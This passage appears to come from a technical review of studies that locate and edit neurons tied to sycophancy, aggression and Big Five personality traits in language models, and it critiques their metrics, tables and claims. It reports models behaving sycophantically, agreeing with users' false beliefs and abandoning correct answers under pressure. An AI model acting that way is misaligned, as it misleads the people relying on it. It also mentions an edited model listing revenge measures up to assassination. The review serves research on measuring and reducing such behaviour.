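| Language technology (NLP) | 91.26% | 50.00% | 50.32% | 49.25% | 89.81% |
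| Philosophy | 90.35% | 50.15% | 53.98% | 79.65% | 90.41% |
| Politics | 50.22% | 79.60% | 86.41% | 49.14% | 50.12% |
| Open-ended, sycophantic choices | 37.04% | 37.04% | 44.44% | 48.15% | 37.04% |
| Open-ended, neutral choices | 69.23% | 61.54% | 53.85% | 50.00% | 69.23% |
| Syco-Bench: picking sides | −0.28 | 0.23 | 0.80 | −1.82 | 0.70 |
| Syco-Bench: mirroring | 4.39 | 2.68 | 2.35 | −0.36 | 4.34 |
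| Syco-Bench: attribution bias | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.77 | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Syco-Bench: delusion acceptance | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.52 | 2.50 |

SAE-guided retraining reduced sycophancy on the philosophy questions far more than either outside method did. On the NLP questions, synthetic data worked equally well, and it did not change sycophancy on the politics questions. Averaged over the three question sets, the SAE-guided model and the synthetic-data model both chose the sycophantic answer about 60 per cent of the time. On Syco-Bench, only mirroring improved.

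The open-ended test has 53 questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had used these questions to train a sycophancy detector in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. The percentages are consistent with 27 questions in one row and 26 in the other, so the SAE-guided model made ten sycophantic choices, as before, and its neutral choices fell from 18 to 16.

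For Gemma-2-9B the results were:

| Test | Unedited | SAE probe | Residual probe | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology (NLP) | 98.59% | 83.36% | 79.88% | 98.60% | 98.69% |
| Philosophy | 98.71% | 60.81% | 69.56% | 98.73% | 99.34% |
| Politics | 74.20% | 86.13% | 92.18% | 74.59% | 73.95% |
| Open-ended, sycophantic choices | 33.33% | 44.44% | 29.63% | 40.74% | 33.33% |
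| Open-ended, neutral choices | 69.23% | 69.23% | 69.23% | 46.15% | 69.23% |
| Syco-Bench: picking sides | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.64 | −0.89 | 0.33 |
| Syco-Bench: mirroring | 4.25 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 5.22 | 3.64 |
| Syco-Bench: attribution bias | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Syco-Bench: delusion acceptance | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.20 | 3.55 | 2.30 |

Three of the four Syco-Bench scores improved this time, but the model accepted delusional statements more readily, as the 2B model had. The residual probe did better than the SAE probe on five of the nine measures and worse on three, so the benefit of the sparse autoencoder is unclear at this size.

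O'Brien and colleagues claim to match or exceed the state of the art on Syco-Bench and all three question sets. Their tables support this for philosophy and, roughly, for the NLP questions. On politics, both models were more sycophantic after retraining than before. O'Brien and colleagues also write that the models made fewer sycophantic choices on the political and open-ended questions, but neither model did so on either kind of question.

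The rise on politics is unlikely to be noise. According to *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), the set combines only 17 topics with 58 user identities. A few topics can therefore change the score a lot, but a 29-point rise would require about ten topics to go from half agreement to full agreement. The rise also appeared with both probes in both models, while the other two methods changed the politics score by about a point at most. The cause is therefore probably something the four runs shared, such as the training examples or the loss.

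In another version of the abstract, O'Brien and colleagues claim that the method "avoids distributional shift", meaning unintended changes in the model's other outputs. They report no test of general ability that could support this, and they warn that training so few units can easily make a model forget what it has learned.

### Reading a score of 50 per cent

In a typical NLP item, a user named Alex Nguyen, a doctoral student who thinks private firms have too much influence over language research, asks whether the model agrees. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses this measure.

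Suppose the user's view is option A in a share q of the items, and the model picks A with probability a whatever the user thinks. Its score is then

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

When q is one half, this is 50 per cent for every value of a. A model that always answers "A" or picks at random scores 50. A model that answers from its own views also scores 50 if users in the test are evenly split on each question. So does a model that follows the user on half the topics and contradicts the user on the rest, even though its answers depend entirely on the user.

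The matching answers are only roughly balanced between A and B. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) gives their positions in samples of 300 items. A model that always chose "A" would score 54 per cent on the NLP sample, 50 on politics and 40 on philosophy, where some questions have up to six options. The 2B model's 50.15 per cent on philosophy is therefore a chance score only if each test question offered one sycophantic answer and one neutral one, as O'Brien and colleagues' description suggests.

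Two variations on each question would separate these cases. The experimenter can reverse the user's stated view, or keep the view and swap the letters of the two options:

| Model | Matches the user | Same answer when the user's view is reversed | Same answer when the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own views | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks "A" | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
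| Follows the user on half the topics and opposes the user on the rest | 50% | 0% | 100% |

In Buchan's example of reversing the user's view, Llama-3-8B-Instruct seems to have a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90 per cent of the time when the user preferred books, which alone would look like flattery, but it disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies.

Questions with known answers are also necessary, because a consistent answer can still be wrong. Wei and colleagues used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. After their training, the larger models rejected these sums even when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model always agreed with the sums. Opinion questions would not reveal a similar failure in Gemma-2-2B. Researchers should also check that the replies are readable. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a small model had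 a low sycophancy score early in training, when only 37 of its 100 pairs of replies could be scored. The researchers required 90, so they discarded that version.

The politics result shows that the retrained 2B model still uses information about the user in some cases, because a model can't reach 80 per cent on a balanced two-choice test without using the user's profile.

A further test should include users who are right, because O'Brien and colleagues built their training prompts around false beliefs, which might teach a model simply to contradict users. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by training the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on each question twice, once with a user who is wrong and once with a user who is right. The same risk appeared in a related model, Gemma-3-4B. When Ma and colleagues trained the whole model to withstand pressure, the rate at which it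 abandoned correct answers about obscure people and places fell by 41.6 points, but it also became 15.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user supplied the evidence.

### Neurons or entries of the residual stream

The decoded vector s has one score for each of the 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Each MLP in that model has 9,216 neurons, so s can't supply a score for every neuron.

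For each chosen index i, O'Brien and colleagues unfreeze column i of the gate and up projections and row i of the down projection. In PyTorch, which most researchers use for such models, column i of the gate and up projections holds the weights that every neuron in the layer applies to entry i of the input. Row i of the down projection holds the weights that every neuron uses to add to entry i of the output. In a layer with five neurons and three entries each in its input and output, choosing one entry unfreezes 15 weights, three in each neuron, whereas choosing one neuron would unfreeze nine weights, all in that neuron.

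In software that stores the matrices the other way round, the same description would pick out neuron i. But the index would still come from a list of 2,304 scores for the residual stream, so the edit could change only the first quarter of the neurons and would match them with unrelated scores.

In a second mismatch, O'Brien and colleagues say they fed the MLP's input to autoencoders that Lieberum and colleagues had trained on the MLP's output. The two vectors have the same length, so the software would give no error. If O'Brien and colleagues did encode the input, the features may not have their intended meanings. If they encoded the output, the scores suit the rows of the down projection but not the columns of the other two matrices.

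If the 3.2 per cent refers to stream entries in the nine selected layers, the edit freed about 74 entries per layer for retraining. Retraining would then slightly alter all of the roughly 83,000 neurons in those layers. The results are evidence that retraining a small share of weights can change sycophancy scores, but they do little to show whether a few neurons are responsible for sycophancy. Xu and colleagues had already used the word "neuron" loosely before this study, applying it to any row of a weight matrix.

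### Comparison with supervised pinpoint tuning

Chen and colleagues chose attention heads by path patching, which directly tests a head's causal effect on the output. They gave a model two versions of a conversation, one in which the user doubts its answer and one in which the user accepts it. They copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes" changed. About 4 per cent of heads had a noticeable effect. When they replaced the outputs of the most influential heads with averages, the rate at which Llama-2-13B apologized fell from 100 to 18 per cent.

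They then retrained 64 heads, which contain about 1.3 per cent of the model's weights. The share of correct answers the model kept when challenged rose from 19 to 87 per cent. Retraining all the weights raised it to 84 per cent but lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 34 to 25 per cent. The model with 64 retrained heads scored 35 per cent on those problems.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tables, by contrast, pinpoint tuning changed none of the three question-set scores by more than 1.5 points. A small change was to be expected, since Chen and colleagues had found an average fall of only 2.2 points on the same sets. Pinpoint tuning teaches a model to stand by a correct answer in a second turn, which O'Brien and colleagues did not test. Their rerun also differed from the original. It took its training examples from a Llama model's answers, and the 48 heads it tuned are 23 per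 cent of those in Gemma-2-2B, against 4 per cent in Llama-2-13B. Pinpoint tuning still reduced delusion acceptance in both Gemma models, while the SAE-guided method increased it.

Chen and colleagues also retrained 64 randomly chosen heads in five separate runs. The model then kept 74 per cent of its correct answers on average, so most of the gain came from the training and a smaller part from the choice of heads. O'Brien and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen indices. The closest comparison is between their two probes, whose highest-scoring entries differed strongly. Both probes still led to lower scores on NLP and philosophy and higher scores on politics, which suggests that the training examples mattered more than which weights could change.

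## Neurons linked to aggressive replies

Lee and colleagues' study of aggression is the nearest published test of steering truculence. They edited 1 to 10 per cent of the neurons in four models, choosing those that respond selectively to aggressive text. Their score was the share of replies that a judge model labelled aggressive or harmful, and in a Qwen model it rose from 3 to 36 per cent. However, switching the neurons off raised the score at least as much as switching them on, and the score doesn't separate a quarrelsome manner from harmful content.

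These edits change many more neurons than the ten or twenty that Liu and colleagues scaled, although the study's title refers to "a few neurons". Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, has 458,752 neurons, so editing 1 per cent of them changes about 4,600.

### Choosing the neurons

Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write two sets of a million texts. For the aggressive set, the model imitated 574 harmful sentences, and the researchers kept the half of its output with the highest toxicity scores. For the other set, it imitated dialogues about positive emotions such as gratitude and pride. The researchers then gave each text to the model under study as the reply to a fixed request, which asked for the most aggressive or violent words and actions for the first set and the most peaceful or positive ones for the second. Because the two conditions differ in topic, mood and request as well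 as in hostility, a neuron that responds to any mention of weapons could be mistaken for an aggression neuron.

For each neuron, the researchers measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each set. They rescaled the two shares to add up to one, giving p′ₐ for aggressive text and p′ₙ for the rest, and computed their entropy:

AAPE = −(p′ₐ log p′ₐ + p′ₙ log p′ₙ)

AAPE stands for aggression activation probability entropy. It is zero for a neuron that is active in only one set and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for a neuron that is equally active in both. A neuron active on 30 per cent of aggressive tokens and 10 per cent of the others has rescaled shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give a score of 0.56. The researchers selected the neurons with the lowest scores.

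A neuron with the opposite preference, active on 10 per cent of aggressive tokens and 30 per cent of the others, also scores 0.56. Lee and colleagues write that low scores mark "aggression neurons" or "non-aggression neurons", but they state no rule for editing only the first kind. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026), a defence against harmful replies that reuses the score, adds such a rule.

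The score also doesn't depend on how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron that responds to 3 in 10,000 aggressive tokens and 1 in 10,000 other tokens scores 0.56 too. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons that respond to particular languages. They excluded rarely active neurons by requiring a minimum activation rate, but Lee and colleagues report no such threshold.

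A neuron counts as active when its gate is positive, whatever the sign of its up-projection. If the up-projection is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector, as the OLMo neuron for "again" does. The score therefore doesn't show whether a neuron pushes the reply towards aggression or away from it.

### Results in four models

The test consists of 75 questions inspired by a psychologists' questionnaire on aggression. They invite the model to be aggressive, for instance by asking how it would take revenge on an adversary or telling it to express its anger as fully as it can. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each reply.

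| Model | Aggressive replies, unedited | Highest share after editing | Number of questions out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 36% | 2 → 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 19% | 6 → 14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 5% | 15% | 4 → 11 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 1% | 5% | 1 → 4 |

The last column converts the rounded percentages into whole questions. Each "highest share" is the maximum over two kinds of edit, four choices of layers and a range of shares from 1 to 10 per cent, which makes 80 settings per model if the researchers tried every whole percentage. Picking the highest of 80 results exaggerates the effect. Suppose editing Llama only changed which questions drew an aggressive reply, and each question still had an 8 per cent chance of drawing one. A single setting would then produce 14 or more aggressive replies about once in 400 tries, but the best of 80 independent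 settings would do so about 17 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 15 per cent for Mistral and 77 per cent for Phi. These figures are rough because the settings overlap, but only Qwen's increase is clearly too large to be luck.

Lee and colleagues edited the bottom, middle and top layers separately to see which mattered. Qwen and Mistral reacted most to edits in the middle layers, where Qwen's score averaged 21 per cent across all settings. In Llama, they single out the bottom layers, but the average there was 8 per cent, the same as the unedited rate, and the peak was 17 per cent. The model's overall peak of 19 per cent must have come from a different choice of layers. Editing neurons across all of Llama's layers gave an average of 7 per cent, slightly below the unedited rate.

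The location of such neurons also seems to depend on the texts used to find them. Two studies used similar entropy scores to look for emotion neurons in the same Llama model. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found them mostly in the middle layers. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found few in the first 25 of the 32 layers and a sharp rise near the top.

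### Masking against activation

Masking, or ablation, sets the chosen neurons to zero. What Lee and colleagues call activation replaces each neuron's value with its average on the aggressive texts. If the neurons produced aggression, masking should reduce it and activation should increase it, but in Qwen both increased it. Masking more than about 8 per cent of neurons in the middle layers raised aggression to a peak of 36 per cent, while activation raised it to a peak of just over 29 per cent. The researchers regard the models' sensitivity to such edits as a safety weakness.

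Masking could have this effect if some of the neurons help the model recognise violent content rather than write it. The selected set may also include neurons that respond more to peaceful text, since the score does not distinguish them from neurons that respond more to violent text.

Other neurons may also take over when some are zeroed. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed neurons selective for anger, the model became 7.9 percentage points better at recognising anger in dialogue. *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?* also reports a slight improvement for anger, although masking the disgust neurons in the same model cut its recognition of disgust from 96 to 37 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that zeroing neurons makes alternative pathways more dominant, and that weakening them avoids this. Their weakening method lowered anger recognition by 10.1 points. But it also selected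 neurons differently, and it strengthened the edit whenever accuracy on a development set failed to fall, so a decline was likely whether or not their explanation is correct.

Basu and colleagues weakened aggression neurons and got safer replies, the opposite of the result in Qwen. Their program monitors the neurons' average activation while the model writes. When the average exceeds a threshold, the program scales the neurons down and adds a steering vector that pushes the model towards non-aggressive text. If the activation stays high, the program substitutes a fixed refusal. Harm scores fell in all seven models they tested, including the same Qwen model. It is unclear how much of the drop came from scaling down the neurons, because the program combines this with the other measures. Basu and colleagues write that suppressing the neurons alone tends to produce degenerate or evasive text.

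### Why aggression does not rise in proportion

In most of the models, aggression peaked when an intermediate share of neurons was edited, then fell or levelled off. In Llama's bottom layers it rose, fell, rose again and fell again. Lee and colleagues attribute this to complex interactions between neurons, but such a curve can also arise without interactions if some neurons increase aggression, others reduce it, and their effects simply add up.

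In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After DPO had made four models less toxic, 52 to 58 per cent of neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, while the others pushed more. The 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the improvement, depending on the model. A set of several thousand neurons is therefore likely to contain many with opposing effects.

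Suppose a model has three questions on which a refusal leads an aggressive reply by 1, 2 and 4 logits. Each step adds more neurons to the edit, and their effects simply add up:

| Share edited | Push towards aggression from the added neurons | Total push | Aggressive replies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2% | +2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3% | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4% | +3 | 4.5 | 3 |

The count jumps because a reply changes only when the neurons' combined effect exceeds the margin favouring refusal. It then drops because the neurons added at 3 per cent have the opposite effect.

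Neurons can also interact, so that the effect of masking one depends on whether another is masked. Suppose neuron A writes a vector that lowers the gate input of a later neuron B from 1 to −3. Swish(−3) is about −0.14, so B has little effect. Masking A returns the input to 1, where Swish gives 0.73, and B becomes active. If B promotes aggressive replies, masking A alone increases aggression, but masking B as well removes the increase. Liu and colleagues' test of neuron pairs could detect this interaction, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

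Some of the drops in aggression score at high doses come from damage to the model. With 5 per cent of its neurons activated, Qwen answered a question about punishment with an organised plan for retaliation. At 10 per cent, it wrote an introduction and then repeated a colon and line breaks. Lee and colleagues recognise this as a collapse rather than an improvement in safety, but they instruct the judge to pass any reply that is illogical and not aggressive, so a broken reply lowers the score. Their examples of masked replies remain fluent at both 5 and 10 per cent.

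### Random neurons and fluency

Lee and colleagues don't report a run in which they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether Qwen became more aggressive because of which neurons they disabled or because they disabled so many.

Tang and colleagues did test random neurons in their work on language. They switched off the neurons selected for one language at a time in LLaMA-2-70B and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. Switching off random neurons lowered the score for Chinese only from 4.30 to 4.18, whereas switching off the 5,153 neurons selected for Chinese lowered it to 2.46. The choice of neurons therefore seems to have mattered there, but the Chinese set was only about 0.2 per cent of the model's neurons, and Qwen's peak came from a far larger edit. A rating of overall quality might also miss a change in safety.

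Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which studies anger in the same Qwen model. They found a direction in each layer that distinguishes angry replies from other emotional ones, and ranked neurons by how far each pushed the residual stream along it. They then zeroed the top neurons and measured how much an anger score fell. The score is the sum of the residual stream's positions along these directions across all layers.

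| Neurons zeroed in each layer | Change in score, top anger neurons | Change in score, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 | −0.3 |
| 8 | −297 | −0.8 |
| 128 | −657 | −10 |
| 512 | −837 | −42 |

The effect is again not proportional to the number of neurons, since 256 times as many produced only about eight times the change. But it has the expected sign and grows steadily, probably because the ranking accounts for the direction of each neuron's effect. The score measures the model's internal state, not its text, so it may be smoother than a count of angry replies.

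Lee and colleagues also show examples from their edited models but give no score for fluency or coherence. Yang and colleagues report log perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. One of their edits to Llama-3.1-8B cut its toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.12 but raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 5.82, so the toxicity score may have fallen partly because the edit damaged the model.

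### Hostile manner and harmful content

The judge marks a reply as a violation if it shows "aggression or harmful behavior", so a courteous reply can count as aggressive. For example, an edited Qwen model answered a question about destroying an opponent with ten numbered measures, ranging from lawsuits to assassination. It kept a businesslike tone throughout and warned of "ethical considerations" at the end. Applied to four simple cases, the instructions would give these results:

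| Reply | Hostile manner | Harmful content | Counts as aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt refusal to agree or help | Slight or none | No | No |
| An insult | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably |
| A threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A polite plan for revenge | No | Yes | Yes |

The measure captures threats and probably insults, but does not separate them from calm advice on how to hurt people. It misses the mildest form of truculence, such as unedited Llama's curt "I can't help with that", which a safety test rightly counts as a safe reply. Low agreeableness as a personality trait is probably a closer match for truculence.

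The neurons may respond more to violent subject matter than to hostility. Basu and colleagues selected the neurons using a set of harmful requests, and the edited models' quality score for summarising news fell by up to 7.6 points. They explain that reports of violence or crime can activate the neurons even though the task is harmless.

Wang and colleagues measured manner more directly. They gave models descriptions of everyday events and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply sounded angry, telling it to focus on tone and attitude. Stimulating selected neurons and attention heads made about 98 per cent of replies angry in Llama-3.2-3B, but only 18 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even at twice the strength. Qwen could write angrily when simply told to, and did so 96 per cent of the time. Under stimulation, 39 per cent of its replies sounded angry when something had gone wrong for the user,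 compared with about 8 per cent otherwise.

Qwen was the easiest of Lee and colleagues' four models to push towards harmful answers, yet it mostly stayed civil in this test. The two edits differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a high aggression score is a poor predictor of a model's tone in ordinary conversation. A test of truculence would need ordinary questions and separate ratings for tone and harm. It would also need users who state an opinion, because the published examples from the 75 questions contain nothing for the model to disagree with.

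## Neurons linked to the Big Five personality traits

Two methods edit neurons to change a model's agreeableness, the Big Five trait whose low end is closest to truculence. Neuron-based personality trait induction (NPTI) alters about 42,000 neurons in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and DPN-LE alters about 1,400. Both make the model's replies clearly more agreeable or more disagreeable, but a prompt with a single adjective works about as well. Published measurements of how much NPTI harms the model's arithmetic vary widely. Neither study tests whether an edited model treats users differently or only describes itself differently.

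### The five traits and their poles

Each of the Big Five traits runs between two opposite poles.

| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative | Practical, conventional |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, disciplined | Spontaneous, casual about obligations |
| Extraversion | Outgoing, talkative | Reserved, fond of solitude |
| Agreeableness | Cooperative, trusting, considerate | Competitive, sceptical, challenging |
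| Neuroticism | Anxious, prone to mood swings | Calm, even-tempered |

Psychologists divide each trait into narrower facets. Those of agreeableness are trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty and sympathy.

### How NPTI finds its neurons

*Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalityBench, a dataset of 180,000 items. Each item pairs a personality description with a question about a situation, such as whether to join a group fitness class or exercise alone. A GPT-4o model generated the questions from behaviours listed in the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality questionnaire, and from everyday topics such as technology and the arts. A separate set of about 90 questions per trait serves as the test.

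The model answers the questions in character, with descriptions of each pole in turn. For each neuron, the researchers measure the share of reply tokens on which its gate is positive, and take the difference between the poles:

δ = P(high) − P(low)

A neuron with δ above 10 percentage points belongs to the high pole, and one with δ below −10 points belongs to the low pole. This method avoids two weaknesses of the entropy score for aggression. The sign of δ separates the neurons for one pole from those for the other, and the model answers the same kind of question for both poles, so a difference in topic is less likely to explain the result. Neuron 12,975 in layer 15, one of the agreeableness neurons, had mostly positive values when the model played an agreeable person and mostly negative values, though close to zero, when it played a disagreeable one.

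Most of the selected neurons are in the deeper layers. But when Deng and colleagues edited a few layers at a time, the middle layers affected the trait scores most, so the number of selected neurons in a layer is a poor guide to its influence.

### How NPTI changes a neuron

NPTI edits the output of the gate, v = Swish(g · x), while the model writes. To make the model agreeable, it changes the two groups of neurons as follows:

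- high-pole neurons: v → v + γ × a₉₅ × f(δ)
- low-pole neurons: v → min(0, v)

To make the model disagreeable, the method swaps the groups. Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual values and γ is the strength, normally 1.4. The weight f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15))) pushes harder on neurons that better distinguish the poles. Without this weight, the trait scores changed little but fluency fell for most traits.

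Suppose a neuron's gate is positive on 55 per cent of tokens in agreeable replies and 25 per cent in disagreeable ones, and its a₉₅ is 0.6. Then δ is 0.30, f(δ) is 0.82, and NPTI adds 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.82 ≈ 0.69 on every token, including those where the gate would otherwise be closed. This is more than the gate usually reaches. A neuron with the same a₉₅ that barely qualifies, with δ = 0.10, would get about 0.32.

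The rule doesn't determine whether a neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. For example, if the neuron's up-projection is −2 on some token, the extra 0.69 makes it subtract another 1.38 times that vector.

### Trait scores and fluency

In the test, ChatGPT rates each reply from 1 to 5 for the trait and again for fluency. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the benchmark, explains how to combine the trait ratings. A reply that should be agreeable keeps its rating r, one that should be disagreeable counts as 6 − r, and the trait score is the sum of the two averages, with a maximum of 10. A model that gives the same replies in both conditions scores r + (6 − r) = 6, whatever r is, so a score of 6 means that the method has no effect. Subtracting 6 from a score gives the difference between the average ratings of the two kinds of reply.

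| Method, on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Agreeableness | Average of five traits | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 9.64 | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 9.72 | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Prompt with a detailed description | 9.68 | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| Shifting selected attention heads (PAS) | 6.48 | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| Adding a vector to one layer (ActAdd) | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.87 |
| Fine-tuning for each pole | 9.87 | 9.61 | 9.84 |

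Averaged over the traits, NPTI matches the detailed prompt and comes close to fine-tuning. Its largest advantage over the one-adjective prompt is on neuroticism, where it scores 9.92 against 7.18. For agreeableness the prompt does slightly better, so prompting is enough for someone who only wants a disagreeable model. Five human judges also ranked the prompt's replies slightly above NPTI's. The prompt was rated higher in two of the three other models as well, scoring 8.46 against NPTI's 7.43 in Mistral-7B and 9.56 against 9.08 in Gemma-2-9B. NPTI was just ahead in Qwen2.5-7B, at 9.87 against 9.79.

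### How DPN-LE uses Cohen's d

Zheng and colleagues, who developed DPN-LE, suspected that many of NPTI's neurons have little to do with personality. They use 1,000 contrast pairs per trait. Both prompts in a pair ask the same PersonalityBench question, but one describes the trait's high pole and the other its low pole. The researchers record each neuron's full activation, the product of gate and up-projection, at the last token of the prompt. Unlike NPTI's measure, this shows whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

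For each neuron they compute the difference between the two average activations:

s = mean(high) − mean(low)

The values of s for all the neurons in a layer make up that layer's steering vector. Cohen's d then compares the difference with how much the activation varies from prompt to prompt:

d = s / σ, with σ = √((σ_high² + σ_low²) / 2)

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.9 on agreeable prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.5 on disagreeable ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then s is 0.4, σ is √((0.16 + 0.09) / 2) ≈ 0.35, and d is about 1.13. In LLaMA, DPN-LE keeps a neuron if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is among the largest 0.5 per cent. The table compares this neuron (A) with three others, using an invented cutoff of 0.3 for |s|.

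| Neuron | Mean, agreeable | Mean, disagreeable | s | σ | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.13 | High set |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.44 | Rejected, too variable |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.00 | Rejected, too small |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −1.25 | Low set |

The two sets are mutually exclusive, as Zheng and colleagues say, in that no neuron belongs to both, but a single neuron may still respond to both poles. If the activations follow bell curves and d is 0.8, a random agreeable prompt produces a higher activation than a random disagreeable one only about 71 per cent of the time.

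In practice, the size filter almost entirely determines which neurons are selected. In layer 12 of LLaMA, 21 per cent of neurons pass the cutoff for d on agreeableness and 40 per cent pass it on openness. Almost all of the largest 0.5 per cent pass, and the d filter removes only 1 to 4 per cent of them in the two noisy cases that Zheng and colleagues examine. They lower the cutoff to 0.3 for Qwen because, they write, its activations differ less between the poles. Yet by their count, more neurons have a d above 0.8 in Qwen's first edited layer than in LLaMA's.

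### What DPN-LE changes

DPN-LE makes the model agreeable by adding γ × s to the activation of every neuron in both sets, and disagreeable by subtracting the same amount. At a strength of 1, the agreeable edit raises neuron A's activation by 0.4 and lowers neuron D's by 0.5. DPN-LE edits about 72 neurons per layer in layers 12 to 31 of LLaMA (counting from zero), and about 92 per layer in layers 14 to 27 of Qwen. That is 0.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers, and about 0.3 per cent of all neurons in LLaMA.

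DPN-LE adds a constant to each activation, which has the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream in each edited layer. That vector is a weighted sum of about 72 output vectors. DPN-LE is therefore close to steering with persona vectors, except that it leaves out most neurons' contributions.

For agreeableness, the effect grows steadily with strength. The trait score is 6.84 at a strength of 0.5, 8.28 at 1 and 9.51 at 1.5, while fluency falls from 9.96 to 9.76 and then 8.74. The curves for aggression are much more erratic. Fluency falls much further for extraversion, to 2.67 at a strength of 1.5, where the lowest possible score is 2.

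The agreeableness score also rises with the number of neurons edited. At a strength of 1, editing 0.1 per cent of neurons in each layer, or about 290 in total, gives a score of 6.82. Editing 0.5 per cent gives 8.28 and 3 per cent gives 9.00. Agreeableness seems to depend on many neurons that each contribute a little, rather than on a single neuron.

### Comparing the two methods

Zheng and colleagues also tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They ran these tests with DPN-LE at a strength of 0.8, but its best trait scores come from higher strengths, up to 1.5, so the table has two columns for DPN-LE. Changes on the two question sets are in percentage points, averaged over the five traits.

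| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | NPTI | DPN-LE, strengths with the best trait scores | DPN-LE, strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.47 | 7.76 |
| Average of five traits | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.02 |
| Average fluency | 9.86 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| GSM8K, high poles | −16.0 | Not reported | −10.3 |
| GSM8K, low poles | −40.8 | Not reported | −5.1 |
| TriviaQA, high poles | −5.1 | Not reported | −6.2 |
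| TriviaQA, low poles | −6.5 | Not reported | −8.2 |

At a strength of 0.8, DPN-LE separates agreeable from disagreeable replies by 1.76 rating points, about half of NPTI's 3.64. The GSM8K results compare a weak personality change with a strong one, and some of DPN-LE's advantage must come from that. A fair test would set both methods to produce the same trait score. On TriviaQA, DPN-LE did slightly more damage than NPTI even at the lower strength. A variant that steers neurons with a smaller d slightly less strongly did slightly less damage than NPTI, but its agreeableness score at that strength was only 7.27.

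In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPN-LE averages 8.89 over the five traits, higher than both kinds of prompt in the same test. On agreeableness it scores 9.62, slightly below the one-adjective prompt's 9.74. Zheng and colleagues did not run NPTI on this model, but Deng and colleagues' own results for NPTI on it average 9.47.

### Whether personality and reasoning share neurons

Zheng and colleagues conclude from NPTI's performance losses that many of the neurons it edits are also used for general knowledge and reasoning. The size of those losses is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues had tested the same model on GSM8K and found far smaller ones. Wei and colleagues report a third set of results, for a method that uses NPTI's 10-point rule to pick neurons separately for each of 30 topics.

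| Change on GSM8K, in points | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Largest fall at any pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, tested by Deng and colleagues | −1.1 | −3.2 | −4.1 (low openness) |
| NPTI, tested by Zheng and colleagues | −15.1 | −33.2 | −66.0 (low openness) |
| Topic-based edit, tested by Wei and colleagues | −6.4 | +1.0 | −9.5 (low openness) |
| DPN-LE at strength 0.8 | −5.8 | +1.1 | −18.8 (high neuroticism) |

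The results for openness probably conflict partly because the edits differed in strength. Zheng and colleagues used a strength of 1.4 for every trait, while Deng and colleagues tested only strengths from 0.4 to 0.9 when tuning for openness. Edit strength doesn't explain the gap for agreeableness, for which both groups used 1.4. The prompts may have differed. Deng and colleagues followed the settings in LLaMA's official documentation, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe theirs.

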